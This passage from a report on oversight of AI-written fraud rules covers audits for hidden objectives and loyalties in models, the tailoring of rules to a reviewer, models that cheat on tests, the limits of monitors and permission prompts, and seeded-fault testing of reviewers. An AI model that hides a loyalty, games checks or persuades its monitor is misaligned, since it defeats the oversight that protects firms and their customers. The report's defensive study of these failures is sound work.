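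One chocolate recipe would have revealed almost nothing about the objective, since many recipes contain chocolate. The objective shows up in what the 52 habits have in common. *Diff Mining* demonstrates this by comparing how strongly the altered model and the original favour each possible next word. Words from individual beliefs, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", stood out, but so did "AI", which pointed to the theme of the whole set.

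Later audits have had mixed results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. With a set of 106 prepared scenarios, it did slightly worse than with ordinary conversation, at 30.9%, partly because the scenarios covered a narrow range of situations. The investigator reliably found behaviours that affected ordinary answers, such as flattery, without any tool.

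A hidden loyalty that rarely affects behaviour is much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models failed until they knew whom the models favoured, and even then detection improved only modestly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that such audits of models with hidden medical biases succeed more often when a model puts its bias into words. Audits can miss real cases too. After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

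The survey *AI Deception* (2025) divides these audits into searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its internal workings. A firm that rents its AI author from another company can usually only question it, and a reviewer who sees only the finished rules can't even do that. But a tendency that affects many rules can still show up in them, much as flattery showed up in ordinary answers. It is more likely to show up across rules for different kinds of fraud than across a dozen versions of one rule. Reviewers are also more likely to spot a hidden preference if they decide in advance whom it might benefit.

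### Who benefits from the exclusions

To look for such a preference, the reviewer can keep a table of every exclusion the AI author proposes, including those in drafts that the firm rejected. Leaving out the rejected drafts would hide part of the pattern. Part of the payment firm's table might look like this:

| Exclusion | Who benefits | Share of exempted payments that are fraudulent | Reason the AI author gave |
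|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants on the trusted list | Large merchants | 67% | Fewer false positives |
| Hotel bookings | Travellers and hotels | 3% | People often book hotels abroad |
| Merchants with over 1,000 orders a day | Large merchants | 21% | Established businesses |
| Cards replaced in the past week | Cardholders | 2% | A replacement card can look like a new account |

The third column comes from the clause-removal test. Any exclusion above the break-even precision of 12% loses the firm money, so the first and third exclusions need a better reason than the AI author gave. The "who benefits" column should also include groups that matter to the AI author's own score, such as customers who complain often and kinds of payment that the firm's automatic checks never test.

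Suppose the reviewer decided at the start of the year to watch large merchants, who account for 10% of payments. By December, the AI author has proposed 40 exclusions, and 12 of them benefit large merchants. If each exclusion had a 10% chance of benefiting them, the reviewer would expect about four. The chance of 12 or more is the sum, for every k from 12 to 40, of

C(40, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k exclusions from 40. The total is about 0.00038, or once in 2,600 cases.

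That figure applies only if the reviewer chose the group beforehand. Someone looking through the table in December for anything unusual could sort payments by country, card type, merchant, device and many other features. If this produced 200 groups of the same size, the chance that at least one would benefit from 12 or more exclusions could be as high as 200 × 0.00038, or about 8%. A pattern found this way is still worth following up, but the fair test is to count how many of the next 40 exclusions benefit the same group.

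The exclusions also have to be independent, and AI authors often reuse their own clauses. If the AI author had written ten clauses and used each one in four rules, the 40 exclusions would reflect only ten decisions, and the 12 would come from three of them. Chance alone would produce three or more about 7% of the time, so the reviewer should count a copied clause only once.

The share of traffic may be the wrong comparison as well. Large merchants might make up 10% of payments but 25% of false positives, perhaps because they sell more abroad. An AI author serving the stated objective would then have good reason to give them about ten of the 40 exclusions, and would give them 12 or more about 28% of the time by chance.

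A normal result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the AI author doubled large merchants' share of exclusions from 10% to 20%, the reviewer would see them in 12 or more of 40 exclusions only about 9% of the time. The reviewer needs a longer series to detect a bias of that size reliably.

When the count is unusual, the reviewer can delete all 12 exclusions together and replay the rules. If less than 12% of the payments the exclusions exempt are fraudulent, the exclusions probably serve the firm's objective, even if others benefit too. If the share is much higher, the firm is losing money for the merchants' benefit, and it should find out what led the AI author to favour them. The cause may be innocent, such as a complaints score that someone at the firm chose years ago.

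### Comparing drafts

The table shows what the AI author has already done. The reviewer can also experiment by changing one thing in the request and asking for new drafts. Each version of the request needs several drafts from fresh sessions, as in the earlier test of a doubtful source.

The simplest experiment is to change the costs in the stated objective. If the cost of a wrong decline rises from $20 to $200, the break-even precision rises from 12% to 200/350, or 57%. An AI author that uses the objective should write narrower rules or choose a milder action. If its drafts hardly change, something else probably determines them, such as a habit from training or the checks that every draft has to pass.

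Another experiment keeps the objective the same and changes what the AI author is told about the reviewer. One request could say that the reviewer prefers high precision, and another that the reviewer prefers to stop as much fraud as possible. Both should state that the firm's costs haven't changed and that the rule has to fit them. Otherwise the AI author might reasonably infer the firm's goals from the reviewer's preference. If the trusted-merchant exclusion appears in 15 of 20 drafts for the first reviewer and 6 of 20 for the second, the difference suggests that the AI author is tailoring its rules to the reviewer.

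Finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one, because an AI author that recognised the experiment might write the same careful draft each time. Højmark and colleagues changed their model's beliefs through training because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. The reviewer can make recognition less likely by putting the change in ordinary requests and not announcing a test.

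In a third comparison, suggested by the loan experiment, the reviewer can swap the names of a large merchant and a small one in the evidence, leave every payment the same, and see whether the exclusion moves with the name. If it does, the AI author is responding to the merchant's identity. That may be legitimate if the AI author knows something relevant about the merchant, but the reason should then appear in the evidence.

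The firm can also give the same request to models from different companies. If four models write the payment rule without an exclusion and the fifth adds one, the reviewer knows which clause to examine first. That exclusion may still be the best idea in any of the drafts, so the reviewer should test it before anyone deletes it.

Agreement between models is less reassuring, because they may overlook the same faults. They learn from much of the same public text, and here they would all read the same evidence. Suppose each of three models overlooks 20% of faults. If their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook the same fault only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But if half of each model's oversights came from one report that misled all three, they would all overlook at least 10% of faults. Models may also game tests in the same way. All but one of the models that Kouremetis tested cheated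 before they were told not to, so a second model may well exploit the same weak check as the first.

The models should work without access to one another's drafts, since Vaid's agents copied what they saw. Giving one of them evidence from a different source, such as frauds that another bank has confirmed, also helps. A few times a year, an experienced analyst could write a rule from the same request before seeing the AI drafts. People have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to come from the same training.

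## Keeping approval from becoming a formality

The checks in the earlier sections protect the payment firm only if the reviewer still carries them out on the fortieth draft of the week, after 39 good ones. A reviewer who approves a rule without doing any check that could have led them to reject it is rubber-stamping. Approval rates don't show rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer with an excellent AI author and a careless reviewer with a poor one might both approve 97% of drafts. To tell them apart, someone has to slip in drafts that should be rejected and count how many the reviewer rejects.

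### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic has done this with commands. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before running a command that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an artificial coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

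Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking faster all along.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Most commands are safe, so approving 97% could be correct, but the experiment makes the figure worrying. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had also written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed almost anything, so they were in effect broad exclusions written by people who found the approvals a nuisance.

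A detection rule resembles a plan because it is a complete proposal with a stated purpose that a reviewer can dispute. But an AI can produce rules in the same volume as approval prompts. A reviewer who receives two drafts a day may well treat them as plans, but one who receives sixty will probably start approving them without reading carefully.

The comparison is loose. People may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot faults, and nobody planted bad plans to test that. The testers had no code of their own at risk, whereas the payment firm's reviewer may have to answer for the losses. On the other hand, the planted command was obviously dangerous, and a bad exclusion usually looks sensible.

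Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic checker that replaces most of the prompts. It compared the checker with people clicking through prompts, not with careful review. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a rule that declines payments would be such a change.

### Automation bias and the prevalence effect

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In fields such as aviation, people have followed wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people annotated data with help from AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing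 so took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections.

The finding about effort matters for the design of a review tool. If approving a rule takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, the tool pushes the reviewer towards approval.

A reviewer may also miss bad rules because they are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly with tasks that resemble airport baggage screening. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and others later concluded that rarity makes people less willing to report a target, not worse at telling targets from other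 objects.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in 125 newly trained airport screening officers in the United States, who detected a larger share of threats when threats were common. But Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people often knew they had just answered too quickly and missed something. When they could take back their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. A payment firm could let its reviewer take back an approval by holding each approved rule until the next morning.

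Reading a rule is much slower than scanning a picture, so the percentages may not apply to rule review. If they did, a reviewer given 1,000 drafts, 100 of them bad, would miss 16% of the bad ones and approve 16 bad rules. If the AI author improved until only ten were bad, the reviewer would miss 30% and approve three. Fewer bad rules would run, but the reviewer would catch a smaller share of the bad drafts. Automation bias probably also grows as the drafts improve, because a long series of good drafts gives the reviewer reason to trust the next one.

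### Evidence from security teams

Some of the best evidence that AI help can improve a person's judgement comes from security teams, and the same evidence shows where it does harm. Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts the suspicious emails employees report, in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group had the same order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

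The agent made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono faked some by attaching false verdicts and plausible reasons to emails. Each queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious.

| Email and the agent's verdict | Judged correctly without AI | Judged correctly with the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% |
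| Harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 83% | 54% |

The differences in the second and last rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict on a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Bono fairly concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. However, its harmless verdicts clearly influenced them.

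The trial's main result is that the agent raised the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93, a 77% improvement. This result applies to the product's usual setup, where the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest. It also depends on the agent's perfect record on a collection with only 11 malicious emails. If the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, F1 would rise to 0.77, and the share of malicious emails caught would not change significantly.

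In the trial, analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, whereas closing cleared emails automatically would catch none. One in 20 of the cleared emails was malicious, and analysts took about 50 seconds per email, so catching one more phishing email would take about half an hour of reading. Bono argues that analysts gain little from this reading because they usually agree with the agent, but an organisation could reasonably pay for it if a missed email might lead to a break-in.

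The "harmless" verdict is the closest match to an exclusion, because an exclusion declares a whole group of events harmless in advance. If an AI author's assurances influence reviewers in the same way, reviewers will miss some bad exclusions they would have caught on their own.

Practitioners worry about the same kind of error. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres and have used language models. Asked to rate five risks of these models, they rated over-reliance highest in almost all interviews, mainly because it could lead them to miss an attack. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." By contrast, only three of 17 people in the earlier interviews by Vermeer and colleagues named misses as a main concern.

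The interviewees attributed over-reliance more to people than to models. They mentioned time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. They also said that a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. One manager expected reviews to lapse gradually, with people skipping one because the tool has been working well, then skipping another. A few interviewees admitted that they don't always check a model's output. The engineers who had tried writing detection rules with models found that the drafts lacked product-specific knowledge and needed careful adjustment.

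The interviewees gave opinions, many of them about problems they expected rather than ones they had seen. The trial measured what analysts did, but with only 25 emails and a tool they had never used before. Neither the interviews nor the trial can show how a reviewer behaves after six months with an AI author that is nearly always right.

### Limits, first judgements and written reasons

The simplest countermeasure is to cap how many rules one person reviews in a day. If a proper review takes 40 minutes and the reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, the cap is nine. An AI author that submits 30 drafts a day would add 21 to the backlog each day, so the firm also has to limit submissions, as Amazon does with RuleForge. Software can discard drafts that add nothing to the existing rule set and rank the others by their net gain in a replay. Drafts over the cap should wait, since approving them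 automatically would defeat the cap's purpose.

Making drafts wait for review can cost money. The payment firm's draft appeared to be worth $34,800 a day before anyone compared it with the other rules, and a firm with several drafts like that in its backlog should hire another reviewer. The evidence for a cap is also thin. It is mainly the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, and 50 prompts may take less time than two rules. The firm would have to find its own limit by measuring whether reviewers catch fewer faults late in the day.

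The evidence is better for having reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI author's rationale. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. In the apartment-price experiments, too, estimating first removed the harm from a visible calculation. Reviewers may dislike this step, though. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

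Anthropic applies the same idea to its automatic checker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's comments, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. When the developers added those comments and the output of Claude's tools to its input, the checker got worse at spotting actions that users hadn't authorised.

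At the payment firm, the review tool could enforce this order by hiding the title, comments and reported precision until the reviewer has chosen "approve", "amend" or "reject". It would then show the hidden information and let the reviewer change the decision, and it should record both decisions. If reviewers often change "reject" to "approve" after reading the rationale, the firm can check a sample of those rules to see whether the rationale supplied a missing fact or was just persuasive.

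The firm can also require a written reason for each exclusion the reviewer keeps. This adds effort to approval, where the experiment with 2,784 people suggests it would do more good. For the trusted-merchant exclusion, "reduces false positives" would not be enough, because removing almost any group of payments can do that. An acceptable reason would be "these merchants bear their own fraud losses under their contracts", which someone else can check.

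The evidence for written reasons is indirect. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Signing a written reason should create some of that accountability. But reviewers in a hurry will paste the same sentence into every form, or have an AI write it, so someone needs to read a few of the reasons each month and ask the reviewers about them.

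### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a rule with a known defect that someone places in the review queue to measure how often reviewers catch such rules. Anthropic's dangerous command and Bono's false verdicts worked the same way. Airports routinely test screeners like this, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then notifies the screener that the image was a test.

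The firm can make a seeded fault by taking a sound rule and adding an exclusion that exempts mostly fraud, or a date that will soon be obsolete. The altered rule needs a title, comments and test figures as convincing as those of a real draft. Reviewers should know that the programme exists but not which drafts are seeded. The release system must block every seeded rule from running, even after approval, and the firm should keep these rules out of the archive its AI author learns from.

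In one quarter, the results might look like this:

| Fault | Seeded | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion that exempts mostly fraud | 8 | 4 |
| Date or threshold that will go out of date | 4 | 3 |
| Condition that can never match | 4 | 4 |
| Loosened condition that only adds false positives | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

The reviewers caught 14 of 20, or 70%. With so few faults, chance could have made a large difference. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true catch rate p at which 14 or more catches would happen only 2.5% of the time. It solves the equation

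C(20, 14) × p¹⁴ × (1 − p)⁶ + … + C(20, 20) × p²⁰ = 0.025

which gives about 46%. The upper end is the rate at which 14 or fewer catches would happen 2.5% of the time, which is about 88%. The reviewers might therefore be missing more than half of the faults or only about one in eight. If they caught ten of 20 in the next quarter, the fall could easily be chance. With 70 catches out of 100 the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%, but at 40 minutes each, those reviews would take about 67 hours.

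The catch rate also gives a rough idea of how many real faults get through. If the 35 bad drafts that reviewers rejected that quarter were 70% of all the bad drafts, there were 50 in total and 15 are now running. Given the interval around the 70%, the number running could be anywhere from 5 to 41.

This estimate assumes that seeded faults are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant faults they already know about, so the catch rate for real faults is probably lower. The best source of realistic faults is the firm's own history, such as rules it approved and later had to withdraw. The total can also hide a weakness. Here, the reviewers caught every condition that could never match but only half of the bad exclusions.

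A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 faults, so the firm should also seed some rules it knows are good and count how many the reviewers reject. Linking pay to either figure would be unwise, because reviewers would then focus on guessing which drafts are tests.

Seeding may improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. If one real draft in 100 is bad, adding one seeded faulty draft for every ten real ones raises the share of bad drafts from 1% to 10%. In the study of airport officers, the officers got better at detecting rare threats after a period in which half of the bags contained a threat and they received immediate feedback. The payment firm could give each reviewer a short monthly session of mostly faulty rules, with the answers straight afterwards. Whether this would work is uncertain, because reviewing written rules is so different from screening bags.

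### AI assistants for the reviewer

An AI assistant is an obvious helper because it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic checker blocked 89% of the 1,053 commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
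| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second line of defence. Of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, they refused only six, or 5%. If they had refused these at the same rate as the rest, they would have refused about 16, so the commands that got past the checker seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

However, the checker's task was easier than reviewing a rule. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, an earlier version of the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that the developers examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An assistant reviewing the trusted-merchant exclusion could likewise notice that the clause lets fraud through but wrongly assume that the firm had accepted this.

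An assistant may also accept what it reads as true. Liu and Gao studied this in October 2026 with language models that look for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code. Each model received notes like those of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes listed a missing safety check as present, and others listed an existing check as missing. Liu and Gao compared the results with those from true notes about the same operations, across 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations.

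False assurances lowered some models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the check and found it. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. The pattern held on average across seven models that Liu and Gao had not used to develop their measure, although neither kind of note swayed one of the seven.

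The models mostly missed faults because they didn't check for them, not because they couldn't detect them. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each note individually, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Telling a model to treat assurances as unverified seemed to help at first, but on new code the gain was smaller and not significant. Using a separate call to check each note, then including the results in the audit, worked better. It raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new code. A model from Alibaba improved by only 6 points, which could be chance.

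The tests used isolated functions, and most of the models had extended reasoning switched off, so stronger assistants may do better. But Bono's analysts showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy fell sharply when the agent gave a false assurance, but did not fall significantly when it raised a false alarm. An AI assistant that reads the AI author's comment that "trusted merchants are low-risk" may well repeat it.

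The payment firm can reduce this risk by giving the assistant one claim at a time, without the AI author's explanation. For the exclusion, the firm could ask for the record numbers of fraudulent payments that the exclusion exempts. The reviewer can check that list in minutes, whereas a verdict of "no problems found" gives them nothing to check. If the list is empty, the reviewer still needs to run the clause-removal test, because people tend to overlook what an automated system doesn't flag.

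The firm should measure the reviewer and the assistant together, using seeded faults that include some the assistant is known to miss. It should also have reviewers do some of their work without the assistant. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI. Several people interviewed by Thurner and colleagues suggested having a second person or model check the first, and one said his team releases a response plan only after at least two people have approved it. If two reviewers each caught 70% of faults independently, 9% would get past both. The real figure would be higher because people share blind spots, as models do, and higher still if the second reviewer could see that the first had approved.

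### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they have to catch.

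Most fraud detection falls outside Article 14 because the Act generally doesn't classify it as high-risk. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but the Act exempts those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits this exemption to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. The payment firm's AI author would probably be exempt. A system that prices life or health insurance would remain high-risk even if it also detected fraud. A European equivalent of MiDAS could fall under the separate entry for public benefits. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to take a system out of the high-risk category.

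The article's requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already in use by those dates generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

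## Releasing the rule in stages and checking it afterwards

A reviewer approves a rule on evidence about past events, and that evidence goes out of date, sometimes without anyone trying to evade the rule. In October 2026 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic to its customers' websites, changed some of the categories its firewall uses to label unsafe requests to AI models. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) warns that existing rules remain valid but will no longer match a category whose name has changed. A customer who approved a rule in September that relied on one of the old names would get fewer matches and no error message.

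More often, a rule becomes less effective because the people it targets adapt to it. Approval should therefore expire on a set date, and the firm needs a way to notice if the rule stops working before then.

### What it costs an opponent to adapt

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each know the other's costs. Like Polygraph's Bayes rules, their filter adds up a score for each word,

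log (P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

which is negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. If the total is above the filter's threshold by an amount g, the spammer looks for the cheapest changes that would lower it by at least g, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered email is worth. In the experiments, adding a word cost 1 and a delivered email was worth 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

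The team tested this on 2,893 emails, 481 of them spam. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam emails, but all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. A second filter, which allowed for the spammer's best strategy, missed 93 when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. This improvement depends on accurate information about what the spammer can change and how difficult each change is, which a real organisation would have to guess.

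The game didn't stabilize when both sides kept adapting. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammer switched to others. When the first words became typical of legitimate mail again, the spammer went back to them.

Fraudsters can also avoid the payment rule's conditions cheaply, even the one on countries, which they only partly control. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat explains that sellers of stolen card numbers let buyers choose the issuing bank and even the postcode. The numbers usually cost $5 to $20 each. A fraudster who resells $150 of goods for half their price receives $75, so a $20 card number from the right country is well worth buying.

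AI probably makes this kind of adaptation faster. Suppose a fraudster knows that "large" begins somewhere below $1,024. Each test payment at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so the fraudster can find the threshold to the nearest dollar with ten payments, using no more than $200 in stolen cards. A person could do this too, but AI agents could do it for many conditions at many firms at once. They also change tactics readily, as some of the models in Kouremetis's tests did when told not to cheat. That experiment didn't involve criminals, so we can't use it to estimate how much sooner a fraud rule will now become less effective.

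### Which SpamAssassin rules lasted

SpamAssassin, the filter whose date rule failed in 2010, has a long public history of rules and the spam they faced. In 2006 Pu and Webb traced how often 495 of its tests matched spam over time. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, the techniques behind 48% of those tests died out or nearly did, 13% lasted, and 39% fluctuated or showed mixed trends. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 emails from 2003 to 2007 and found that 51% died out and 31% lasted. They had to create their own definitions, and their "extinct" group includes techniques that never appeared in the emails, so the two studies agree only roughly.

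In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of the SpamAssassin filter on 2.2 million spam emails from 1998 to 2010. They compared how common each spamming technique was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it.

| What the rule looks for | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|
| A fake message identifier in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
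| An invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| A subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| A sending computer whose name suggests a home connection | 1% | 7% |
| A sending computer that gives no domain name | 3% | 9% |

Spammers could fix the first three by editing a template or updating their software. Five of the ten lasting techniques the team lists concern the name a computer gives when it connects to deliver mail. By then, much spam came from hijacked home computers, and finding different computers is harder than rewriting a subject line. This pattern fits Dalvi and colleagues' model, although spammers may also have kept some techniques because the filter added few points for them.

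Most releases did best on spam from the year before they came out. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any of the other five releases on over 65% of 2006 spam, but on less than 30% of 2007 spam. Replaying a rule on last year's events may therefore make it look better than it will be on new ones.

Old spam techniques also persisted. In 2010 the newest release was the best for 60% of spam, while the 2007 release was still the best for more than 15%. Calais Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter that follows only the latest spam may let older kinds through again. When an approval expires, someone should review the rule again, because deleting it automatically could reopen an old gap.

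### When a rule changes its own evidence

Manapat describes a model that Stripe trained to block fraud and put into use. A year later, the company trained another in the same way, with the same features and the same amount of data, but it did much worse, both on past payments and in live use. Fraudsters' adaptation was not the main reason, though it was the obvious explanation.

Manapat attributes the large drop to Stripe's own blocking, although fraudsters had also changed their behaviour to some extent. The first model had stopped many fraudulent payments, so their outcomes were missing from the data for the second model. According to PyData's abstract of another Stripe talk, models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had blocked. Manapat gives no figures for the drop, so the case shows that the problem can occur but not how large it usually is.

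An AI author could make a similar mistake if it read only the firm's records. After a year of the payment rule, those records would contain almost no confirmed fraud among large cross-border payments from new accounts, because the rule had declined those payments. The AI could then propose deleting the rule as unnecessary.

### Two updates that failed within minutes

A rule can also fail before anyone has time to adapt to it. On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare released a firewall rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages. The rule ran in shadow mode, which Cloudflare calls "simulate", so it couldn't block anything. But the first alarm came three minutes later, and Cloudflare soon lost 80% of its traffic.

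*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) traces the outage to one text pattern in a firewall rule. In simplified form, the pattern matches any characters, any characters again, an equals sign, and then any characters. The matching program tries different ways of dividing the text between the first two parts. It needs 23 steps to match "x=x", but 555 if 20 x's follow the equals sign. On real web traffic, the rule used up the capacity of the processors that handled web requests across Cloudflare's whole network. Staff couldn't switch the firewall off until 14:07, partly because the outage had locked them out of their own tools.

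A person had approved the rule, and it had passed a large collection of test requests. Those tests checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests, but not how much processor time it used. Cloudflare released its ordinary software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent firewall rules everywhere within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It released this rule the same way, even though there was no emergency.

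On 19 July 2024, a detection update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never had to read a value for it. The new update required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

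CrowdStrike's validator had passed the update because it also assumed there would be 21 values. No test had put a specific value in the last field. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the company relied partly on the success of earlier updates of this type, and that it staged releases of its main software but not of its detection updates. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software to be back online.

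Cloudflare had no test for processor time, CrowdStrike had no test for the 21st field, and neither company released its rules in stages. Both updates were meant only to observe, and CrowdStrike's was gathering data on possible new attack techniques. A rule in shadow mode still runs, so shadow mode should begin on only a few machines.

These were failures of execution, and nothing suggests that either update served the wrong objective, so an acceptance statement about harm and costs would not have prevented them. A staged release would probably not stop the payment firm's trusted-merchant exclusion, because the exclusion causes no crashes and may well reduce complaints.

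Cloudflare had two more global outages in late 2025, after other kinds of configuration change. In 2026 it reported that it now releases most such changes gradually, while software monitors the network and restores the old version if something goes wrong.

### Shadow mode, a small share and full use

How long a stage should last depends on how quickly the faults it is meant to reveal would show up. Ten minutes on a few servers would probably have exposed Cloudflare's pattern, whereas a payment firm may wait two months for a cardholder to dispute a fraud. The firm's plan might look like this:

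| Stage | What it can reveal | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Crashes, slow patterns, empty fields and the number of matches on current payments | An hour on a few servers, then a week on all of them |
| Acting on 20% of customers | Complaints, support calls and effects on shared lists | A week |
| Full use | Fraudsters' responses and, with a control sample, the rule's true errors | Until the approval expires |

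Shadow mode also lets the firm see how flagged payments turn out, because they still go through unless another rule stops them. At 300 matches a day, the firm will eventually learn the results of 2,100 payments from a week in shadow mode. But it forgoes the draft's estimated net gain of $34,800 a day, or about $244,000 over the week. Staying in shadow mode for another 60 days, the time Manapat allows for disputes to arrive, would cost about $2.1 million. The firm would do better to have analysts call the cardholders behind a random 100 matches during the week, then check the rest of the results as they arrive.

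The next stage should apply the rule to a random 20% of customers, keeping the same customers throughout. If the firm instead applied it to a random 20% of payments, a fraudster whose payment the rule declined could try again with an 80% chance of avoiding the rule.

To find a problem that affects one in every 100 declined customers, the firm needs about 300 declines, which gives it a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the rule acts on a share s of customers, it makes 300s declines a day and reaches 300 in 1/s days. The gain that the firm forgoes in the meantime is

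(1 − s)/s × $34,800

or about $661,000 over 20 days at 5%, but only $139,000 over five days at 20%. The smaller share is still safer against a fault that makes the rule decline everything, because it would stop 50,000 payments a day, not 200,000. The firm can get most of that protection by starting at 1% for an hour. It should then keep the 20% stage going for a full week, since weekend customers may differ from weekday ones.

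### Owners, expiry dates and withdrawal

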